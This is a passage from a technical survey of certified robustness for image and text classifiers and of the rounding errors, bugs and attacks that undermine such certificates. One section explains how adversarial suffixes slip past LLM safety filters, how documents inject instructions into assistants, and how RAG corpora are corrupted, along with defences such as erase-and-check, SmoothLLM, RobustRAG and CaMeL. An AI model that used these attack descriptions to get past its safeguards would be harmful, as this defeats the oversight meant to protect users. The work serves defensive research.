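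This works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to a single one. Rotating a digital image twice is not exactly the same as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the image slightly. *TSS* (2021), by Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and co-workers, therefore certifies rotations using a grid of angles. At each grid angle, standard Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball around the rotated image, and the proof is complete if these balls cover every rotation in between.

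The grid sometimes has to be very fine. For small angles, rotating the black and white picture changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 29 per degree, so a radius of 0.5 covers only 0.017 degrees in each direction. Covering −30 to 30 degrees would take nearly 1,800 angles. Most photographs have softer edges and need fewer. *TSS* reports a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees, the first substantial result of this kind for images of that size.

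The rotation guarantee covers images that a program has rotated using a particular interpolation method. Turning the camera produces slightly different pixels because the sensor records the scene again. It also brings new parts of the scene into the corners, which the program would have to fill with black.

Sideways camera movement is harder still to certify, because nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a movement of one centimetre shifts an object two metres away by 2.5 pixels and one 20 metres away by 0.25. Computing a certificate therefore requires the distance to every visible point, as well as information about what lies behind the nearer objects, because the movement may reveal it. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hanjiang Hu and co-workers (2022) used three-dimensional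 models of rooms to supply this information, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those models are.

### Replacing words

The oldest approach for text gives each word a list of permitted substitutes. A sentence of ten words with five substitutes each has 6^10 versions, or about 60 million. If the classifier adds up a score for each word, we can find the worst version by picking the worst of the six options at each position, which requires 60 scores. A neural network combines the words, so the worst choice at one position can depend on the choices at the others.

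With interval bounds, a program does not have to list every version of the text. Suppose the embeddings of "good", "great" and "fine" are (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The smallest box containing them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second. The program can carry one such box per word through the network, as it does for pixels. The box also contains (3, 2), which is not the embedding of any of the three words, so the bound may be looser than necessary.

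*NLP Verification* (2024) reviews this work alongside methods that use random smoothing and zonotopes, which are explained below. One of these methods, DeepT, certifies transformers against synonym substitutions. All these guarantees depend on the synonym lists. They do not cover substitutes missing from the lists, and they usually do not cover inserted or deleted words. If a listed substitute changes the meaning of a particular sentence, the set of allowed inputs is too large.

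### Deleting words at random

Certificates based on random deletion cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. The smoothed classifier deletes each token with a fixed probability, classifies the remaining text and takes a vote over many randomly deleted copies. If an attacker replaces r tokens and the deletion probability is 0.9, all r replacements are deleted with probability 0.9^r. In that case, the same deletions would leave the same text from the original input. The vote share of class A can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r.

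If class A starts with 95% of the vote, five replacements leave it with at least 54% and six with at least 48%. The certificate therefore covers five edits. These can be of any kind, because insertions and deletions reduce A's share by no more than replacements do.

The classifier then has to work with only a tenth of the text, and even a unanimous vote would certify only six edits. Certifying more edits requires deleting more text, which suits long, redundant inputs. RS-Del, a 2023 method for detecting malicious programs, reached a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes. With a simple majority vote, a radius of 128 requires deleting more than 99.4% of the file. That rate would almost always delete every word of a 20-word review, so AdaptDel adjusts the rate to the length of the text.

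### A Lipschitz constant for edits

Certifying a text by deletion requires thousands of runs of the classifier. The Lipschitz certificates described earlier require only one run, and the Lipschitz condition, as Brau and colleagues define it, applies to any distance, including edit distance. Using these certificates for text requires a bound on how much one edit can change the classifier's scores.

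In a network that adds up the results from every group of three neighbouring characters, replacing a character changes three groups. Inserting one breaks up two groups and creates three. The later groups shift by one place, which doesn't affect the sum. If each group contributes between 0 and 0.3 to the margin, one edit can reduce the margin by at most 0.9, so a margin of 2 is enough to certify two edits.

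In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), Elias Abad Rocamora and co-workers extended this idea to networks with several convolutional layers and trained them to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. On AG-News, a collection of news articles in four categories, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one changed character and 13.93% for two. The method was about 10,000 times as fast as earlier ones, but it only works on a simple type of network, and many ordinary typing errors change more than two characters.

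### Bounds inside a language model

Researchers have also tried to bound language models directly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard tool, the zonotope, a shape defined by a center and a list of directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Two numbers can share a factor e. If one is 1 + 0.5e and the other is 2 − 0.5e, their sum is exactly 3, whereas separate intervals would allow anything from 2 to 4. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. For a nonlinear layer, the method uses a linear approximation and adds an interval that contains the error.

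Attention makes this computationally demanding because it multiplies pairs of tokens. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, represents each token with 768 numbers, so a full zonotope for one attention score would need about 590,000 directions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the scores in about a second per text without writing out the directions. For one kind of statement about attention in the model's second layer, it certified 47.9% of those tested under embedding changes of 0.001, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

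These certificates cover one component of an old model, and the test used only five texts. Like the embedding balls discussed earlier, the certified set contains no prompt that a person could type except the original.

### Checking prompts with tokens removed

A certificate for a chatbot has to be based on what an attacker can do to a prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it as harmful. The defence, erase-and-check, removes tokens and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

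If the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, erase-and-check removes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt and runs the filter on each of the 21 versions. One of these is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, erase-and-check blocks the prompt whatever tokens the attacker added. The proof does not depend on how the filter works.

The number of calls grows quickly when the additions can be elsewhere. For a received prompt of 100 tokens:

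| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered | 3 | 166,751 |

The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter recognises without added tokens. If the filter recognises 90% of harmful requests, erase-and-check is certain to block that 90% with up to 20 tokens added. Harmless prompts have no guarantee, and the defence can block more of them by mistake, because the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt and one false alarm is enough to block it. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would block 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure should be lower because the versions are so similar, but it cannot fall below 1%.

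The certificate covers the filter's decision when up to the stated number of tokens are added. It does not cover changes to the words of the request or what the language model would have answered.

SmoothLLM, also from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random and goes by the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the text an attacker adds to the prompt stops working once at least k of its characters change. Suppose the added text has 20 characters and each changes with probability 10%. If k is 2, the attack fails in 61% of the copies, and a vote over 11 copies gives a safe result 77% of the time. If k is 5, the attack is certain to fail in only 4% of the copies, so the guarantee gives practically no assurance that the vote will be safe.

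Nobody can compute k for attacks that do not exist yet. An image certificate assumes a limit on the size of the change and proves the rest, while this one also assumes how the model will react. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the condition by allowing a small probability that an attack still works, which it estimates from known attacks. The resulting figure is more realistic but depends on the attacks that researchers have measured.

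### Corrupted documents and injected instructions

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker may have written some of those documents. Chong Xiang and co-workers proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). It has the language model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the proof is the same as for the bands of an image. One corrupted document controls one answer, so it can reduce the lead by two votes. If seven of ten documents support the first option and two support the second, the lead is five, so the result is safe against two corrupted documents but not three. For longer answers, RobustRAG counts keywords or combines the model's predictions for each next token.

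Because the system reads each document separately, it can't answer a question that requires facts from two of them. The guarantee fails if the attacker places more documents among the search results than the proof allows for, and it doesn't protect against errors in the genuine documents.

An assistant that sends emails or makes payments faces a further risk, because it may follow instructions in a document as if they came from the user. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-workers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits what a document can influence. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes the documents but can't take actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

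This guarantee comes from ordinary software and doesn't depend on how either model responds to a text. It proves that the assistant follows the rules, but the assistant's answers can still be wrong, because a document can mislead the second model into writing a false summary. Rules that are too loose will also permit harmful actions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for such assistants, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

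### Why rewording is hard to define

None of these certificates covers every way of rewording a text. "The shop shuts at noon" and "Closing time is twelve" mean nearly the same but have no word in common. Adding "not" to a sentence is only one edit, yet it reverses the meaning. An edit distance large enough to cover the rewording about the shop therefore also covers a huge number of texts with other meanings, and a classifier that gave them all the same label would be useless.

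Defining a set of rewordings requires a test for whether a text belongs to it. Checking whether two texts mean the same thing requires understanding both, which is at least as hard as the original classification task. If a language model is used as the test, the certificate holds only for the rewordings that the model accepts, and the model can be wrong.

Developers could instead define the set as all the texts that a particular paraphrasing program can produce, or as a region around the embeddings of some examples. Both definitions are precise enough for a verifier to use. But a person may well find a rewording outside the set, and the proof doesn't show how often this will happen. Developers can estimate that only by testing new rewordings, which reintroduces the uncertainty that the certificate was meant to remove.

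## Errors in the certifying program

The theorems behind robustness certificates are about real numbers, but the programs that issue the certificates round almost every number they compute. The programs can also contain bugs. Rounding errors and bugs can each produce a false certificate, with an adversarial example inside the set that the proof is supposed to cover.

### How rounding produces a false certificate

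Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits and the 32-bit format about seven. When an exact result falls between two numbers the format can store, the computer normally returns the nearer one, which may be too high or too low.

A computer that keeps only two decimal places can certify a radius that is too large. If a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) gives an input a score of 1, the input is at an ℓ2 distance of 1/√2, or about 0.7071, from the decision boundary. The computer rounds this up and certifies a radius of 0.71. A change of length 0.709 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 1.003, so the prediction flips inside the certified radius.

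Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, showed that the same thing happens with number formats in actual use. They searched very close to the edge of the certified radius, where ordinary attacks are too coarse to find the gap that rounding leaves. For one handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925. A change with a computed length of 333.6087764918924, just under that radius, flipped the prediction.

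The computed length of a perturbation is rounded, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. The looser test counts a violation if the computed length is within the certified radius. The stricter test counts one only if a guaranteed upper bound on the true length is within that radius.

| Model | Certification method | Violations, looser test | Violations, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
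| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons | Mixed-integer programming | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same, with hidden weights forced to be positive | Mixed-integer programming | 60.76% | not tested |

Every cell should be zero. For the random classifiers, the rate levels off near 50% because rounding raises the radius about as often as it lowers it.

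These rates don't apply to ordinary certificates. For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then asked the verifier to certify a ball whose radius was exactly the distance to that example. Few images in a normal evaluation lie so close to the limit. An image file with 256 levels per pixel also can't store a difference in the thirteenth decimal place.

Violations were also reported for randomized smoothing, at rates of up to 21.11%, but rounding probably explains few of them. The 21.11% rate came from a test with only 100 noisy copies per image at σ = 7. With 10,000 copies it fell to 4.79%, and at σ = 1 the attack succeeded on one image out of 2,115. Near the edge of the radius the vote can be almost tied, so a small sample can easily give the wrong class, and the attack was allowed 1,000 tries per image.

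### Rounding outward

No fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is always large enough to cover rounding errors, because they accumulate with the number of operations and grow with the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. The error was tiny relative to the radii, which were above 10^16, but a margin of 0.1 would not have covered it.

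Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives a guarantee that holds despite rounding errors. After every operation, the program rounds the lower limit of each interval down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. On the two-decimal computer, 1/√2 becomes the interval from 0.70 to 0.71, and the program certifies the lower limit, 0.70. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random linear classifiers this way, their attack found no violations under either test. They left applying the method to neural network verifiers for later work.

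Some verifiers already account for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state, in a description included by Kaulen and colleagues, that its bounds stay valid in floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN runs on 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

Even a certificate computed without error usually applies to an idealised network that uses exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds, so its scores can differ slightly from those in the proof. Murray studies this second gap in work on Lipschitz certificates.

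### Lipschitz constants that come out too low

If a program's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is too low, the certified radius is too large. Programs usually use the power method to estimate a layer's constant, which is the largest singular value of its weight matrix M. The method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, and measures how much M stretches the result. M stretches no vector by more than its largest singular value, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and stopping early produces radii that are too large.

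Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value of a matrix M from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value. Each round replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values and makes the largest one larger relative to the others. After the last round, the program takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring by taking one square root per round.

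Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the true constant is 2. Starting the power method from (1, 1) gives:

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

With the estimate of 1.581, the certified radius would be 26% too large. If the power method started from (0, 1), it would return 1 however many iterations it ran, and the radius would be twice the correct one. Stopping Gram iteration early, by contrast, only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

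### A model certified on 98% of inputs and broken on most of them

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports finding three exploitable faults in the program that Klas Leino and co-workers released for GloRo, the training method with a "not certified" class.

The worst error was in the power method. After each multiplication, the program divided the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable. It added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This makes almost no difference to a vector of ordinary length, but if the length is far below 10⁻⁹, the division leaves the vector much too short and the estimate of the Lipschitz constant comes out too low. The error occurs in layers with very small weights and is not caused by stopping the method early.

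Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely changes what the network computes. GloRo's program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for the resulting network at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. Accuracy under the worst attack was therefore at most about 13%.

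Someone could publish such a model, and users who honestly ran the standard certifier on it would still get the false robustness figure.

Another fault was in how the program handled ties. When it looked for the winning class's strongest rival, it excluded every class with the winner's score instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained and the program certified the input at any radius, even though an input with tied scores lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 models. The last fault was a rounding error. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and so certified every input.

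### A certifier with a proof of its own

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker that proves code meets its specification, which in this case was the definition of robustness. The program uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions instead of floating point. To keep the fractions short, it cuts them to 16 decimal places in each iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with an ancient method that always approaches the true value from above.

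The proof cost almost nothing in certified accuracy:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

GloRo's unverified program gave figures at most 0.22 points higher for the same models, none of which triggered its bugs. The program computes the bounds once per model, and each certificate then takes about eight milliseconds.

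The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the program accepts only networks made of fully connected ReLU layers without bias terms. The best Lipschitz networks of the time, which used other layers and unverified certifiers, reached 78.1% at the same radius. The proof also assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra and treats the network as if it ran in exact arithmetic.

### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

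Bugs in a general-purpose verifier are harder to notice because nobody knows the right answer for difficult inputs. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof is accepted. In the 2023 verification competition VNN-COMP, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No tool refuted ACT's 200 transformer proofs in 2026, but they could be unsound too.

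Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random perturbation near the edge of the allowed set and trained the network to misclassify that one point by a small margin. They also used adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the set correctly. These goals conflict, so each training step also reused adversarial perturbations from up to 300 earlier epochs to keep the network classifying them correctly.

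The benchmark contains 206 planted counterexamples, spread over 26 small networks, that neither projected gradient descent (1,000 starting points, 5,000 steps each) nor AutoAttack found. In the two networks where this was measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps to explain why the attacks missed them. The benchmark also includes ordinary inputs, so developers can't assume that every answer should be "not robust".

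Any tool that reports a proof for one of the 206 inputs has a bug. With their standard splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported proofs for all ten planted cases in two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of numbers with its mean. Both tools used the same library, auto_LiRPA, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps, and when they did, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

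The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 cases planted in one tanh network and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could run the transformers. Finding no false proofs is limited evidence that a tool is sound, because inputs on which it runs out of time don't test its soundness.

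### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so one error cancels 15 successes. In the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues recorded these incorrect results:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
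| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image-generating networks |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no errors. The counts include both false proofs, which endanger anyone who relies on the tool, and missing counterexamples, which are harmless. A counterexample is missing when a tool reports a violation but supplies no valid input to show it. Agate, an early prototype, received no credit for counterexamples on any benchmark, so many of its 955 errors may be missing counterexamples.

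Planted counterexamples are also becoming easier to find, so new networks will need better-hidden ones. In the 2024 tests, most tools found few or none. On the 60 SoundnessBench instances in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39.

### When the verdict depends on the machine

When two tools disagree, the competition requires the one that reports a violation to prove it, because the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. But rounding affects this check too. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance. A network can be robust within the exact limits and vulnerable just outside them, so one tool could prove robustness, another could submit a counterexample from just outside the limits, and both would count as correct.

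The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check the resulting scores. If the scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any proof reported by another tool. If they only come within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute other tools' proofs.

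The verdict can still depend on hardware, because the order of additions affects rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and returns 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and returns 101. Processors split long sums differently, so the same network can return slightly different scores for the same input. If the top two classes are nearly tied, the predicted class can change. The organisers check each tool's counterexamples on the type of processor its team chose, so the same borderline input could in principle pass for one team and fail for another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the software fixed makes such verdicts repeatable but can't make them independent of the implementation.

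### Noise that isn't fair

Randomized smoothing also assumes that the noise is Gaussian with the stated σ. Computers generate this noise by running a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random, and converting the output to that distribution.

Suppose the true distance to a linear classifier's boundary is 0.42, and the program calculates the radius using σ = 0.5, but the noise added to the copies has σ = 0.25. The classifier then returns the original class for 95% of the copies, instead of the 80% expected at σ = 0.5. The formula converts that 95% into a radius of 0.84, twice the true distance. Taking more samples would not correct the radius, because it would only make the estimate of the 95% more precise.

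Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator can cause such errors on purpose. Replacing the Gaussian distribution with another one worked but was fairly easy to detect. A subtler attack changed one bit in every 64 in the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. This made the reported robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings.

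The attacker needs access to the software on which the certifier runs, and someone with that access could do other damage. But users who inspect a model carefully may never check the random number generator it uses. In cryptography, a generator suspected of containing a US National Security Agency backdoor has already become a standard and the default in a commercial security library. Dahiya and colleagues argue that the official tests for such generators need updating for machine learning.

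### How to check a certifier

The simplest check is to attack every input that the program certifies, at the certified radius. If an attack succeeds, the certificate for that input is false. A standard attack would have shown that GloRo's 98.42% was wrong. The test inputs should include some with tied or nearly tied scores, because ordinary test images would not have revealed GloRo's second bug.

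Testers can also run the network on sample inputs and compare every neuron's value with the limits the verifier computed for it. A value clearly outside its limits reveals a bug even if the final verdict is right. ACT includes such a check.

Attacks can miss real counterexamples, so the next step is to test the certifying program on networks with planted counterexamples, as SoundnessBench does. These networks should use the same layers and settings as the deployed one, since the fault in auto_LiRPA appeared only for certain block spacings. If the program produces a false proof, DelBugV can shrink the network to a small one that still triggers the bug.

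Testing can't rule out rounding errors, so the certifier should use outward rounding or exact fractions, and any approximation should underestimate the radius. A safety margin is sound only if it is derived from a bound on the rounding error.

The certificate should describe the system that will run. Changing the processor, the software version or the number format can change the scores, so testers should keep all three the same and repeat the checks after any change. The same applies to the random number generator in randomized smoothing, where testers should check the distribution of the final noise as well as the random bits used to produce it.

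### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a much simpler program to check, so that users need to trust only the checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that records every case split, with a list of multipliers for each final case. The multipliers combine the case's linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

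The two-neuron network from earlier is a small example. Its margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. When both neurons are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, so a counterexample would need 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. Multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. Together these require 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The proof for this case consists of the multipliers, 1 for the counterexample's condition and 2 for the input limit. However the verifier found them, the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the cases in the tree cover the whole set.

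Checking one case takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) likewise has the checker use exact fractions, so a rounding error in the solver can't go undetected. Both papers support their methods with small worked examples, which don't show how well the methods would work on large networks.

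The main obstacle is the size of the whole proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that in the proof-producing version of Marabou, the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing the proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. The flight-controller benchmark described earlier needed 5.3 million cases after clipping, and a proof in this format would need a list of multipliers for each final case.

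Proof checking is much further ahead for SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical formulas. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) recounts how researchers in that field added hints to their proofs so that the checker no longer has to search for each step. They also have a formally verified checker, and checking a proof can now be faster than finding it. For neural networks, VNN-COMP still accepted a verdict of "robust" without a proof in 2026, and its organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

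## Attacks the certificate does not cover

Even a certificate with a checked proof and no rounding errors covers only the perturbation set it names. The proof shows that the classifier gives x′ and x the same class if x′ lies in S(x), and it implies nothing about inputs outside S(x). For example, the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.4 at (1, 1). A change of length 100 in the direction of the weights leaves the prediction the same, while one in the opposite direction flips it. The certificate is true in both cases because both changes exceed the certified radius.

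The proof also assumes that the classifier f is fixed. An attacker can therefore get around it either by moving the input out of the set or by changing the classifier through its training data or stored weights.

### A wrong label with a strong certificate

The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), is the best-known demonstration that an attack can make a certified classifier return a wrong class and issue a certificate for it. That certificate often has a larger radius than the certificate for the original image.

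Ordinary attacks keep the norm of the perturbation small. The Shadow Attack has no such limit. It looks for a perturbation δ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

attack score − λ₁ × average colour change − λ₂ × roughness − λ₃ × colour mismatch

Roughness, or total variation, measures how much δ differs between neighbouring pixels. The colour mismatch measures how differently δ changes red, green and blue. The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the weight of each penalty. The resulting δ is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which people hardly notice even when its norm is large. For example, brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 of its 256 levels adds no roughness or colour mismatch, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.2.

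The attack's objective includes both a wrong class and a strong certificate. Against randomized smoothing, the attack adds noise to 400 copies of the altered image and adjusts the perturbation δ so that the network assigns as many of them as possible to the same wrong class. This moves the image deep into that class's region, where the smoothing theorem gives it a large certified radius.

The certified radius is measured from the image the classifier received, not from the original. If the original were within that radius, the classifier would give it the same wrong class. So if the classifier labels the original correctly, a valid certificate for the wrong class means that the attacker moved the image farther than that radius.

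Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On images for which the classifier did not abstain, the attack always found an adversarial example. A version that changed all three colours identically succeeded 98.5% of the time. The mean certified ℓ2 radii were:

| Images | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
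| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On ImageNet, the attacked images' radii are not larger on average at the two higher noise levels, although the paper describes them as larger. To save computation, the attack on ImageNet tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a full search might have found larger radii.

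The second target was CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that combines CROWN's bounds with intervals. On 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, between 46% and 50% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, with small and large networks averaged separately. On 17 networks trained for 8/255, the share was about 33%. In all four groups, this was higher than the share of natural images with a correct label and a certificate. The paper's text gives a success rate of about 15% at 2/255, which contradicts its table. The definition of success doesn't exclude images that the networks misclassified before the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

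Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the attack does not invalidate any certificate. They warn that "certifiable defenses are not inherently secure" and that a certificate is a poor indicator of whether a label is correct.

An obvious defence is to reject images with a small certified radius. This would reject more natural images than attacked ones on CIFAR-10 but would work better on ImageNet, at least against this version of the attack. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. In their view, only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information. Another defence is to train a detector to recognise the smooth patterns, but an attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the attack score, a problem that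 Carlini and Wagner demonstrated in 2017.

### Just beyond the radius

An attack can succeed with a smaller change than the Shadow Attack's. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the certificates to search for the smallest perturbations that fool smoothed classifiers.

The attack has two stages. In the first, it moves the image in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead. It computes the certified radius at the image's current position and steps slightly further, because the certificate guarantees that a shorter step would fail. An ordinary attack has to guess how far to step.

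The second stage starts once the class has changed. The new image has a certificate too, but for the wrong class. If the image lies 2.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can move it 0.49 back towards the original and be sure that it keeps the wrong class. Repeating this step shrinks the perturbation.

The table compares this method with projected gradient descent (PGD) at σ = 0.5. The sizes and times cover successful attacks only.

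| Images | Attack | Success | Median ℓ2 size | Typical excess over certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 s |

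On the two small datasets, the guided attack was several times faster and found slightly smaller perturbations at nearly the same success rate. On ImageNet it failed much more often. Its median perturbation there was smaller, which may be partly because it succeeded only on the easier images, although its perturbations were also closer to the certified radius.

The ImageNet sizes matter more than the speed. An ℓ2 change of 1.14 is equivalent to changing about 84,500 of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image by one level each, so an attacker can leave the certified ball with a change that nobody would see. A larger certified radius would stop this particular attack, but as the MNIST results at 0.4 showed, the ball will eventually include images of another class if it keeps growing.

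*A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) applies the idea to models that assign a class to every pixel.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a system should publish only the predicted class. Keeping the radius secret is not enough, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate it. They did not test how well this advice works, and it helps only against attackers who have to query the system, since someone with a copy of the model can compute the certificates directly. Publishing a radius does not weaken the guarantee within that radius.

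### Blur, brightness and objects in the scene

A certified model may also withstand changes that its certificate doesn't cover. Researchers have tested this, with mixed results, on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, versions of the usual test sets with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and added noise.

*MNIST-C* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of corrupted digits, reports that every adversarial defence it tested made more errors on them than an ordinary network. *CTBENCH* (2024), however, found that newer certified training methods improved accuracy on most corruptions compared with standard training. The exception was brightness, where both certified and adversarial training failed. Adversarial training helped more than certified training on images with stripes across them, but less on digits reduced to their outlines.

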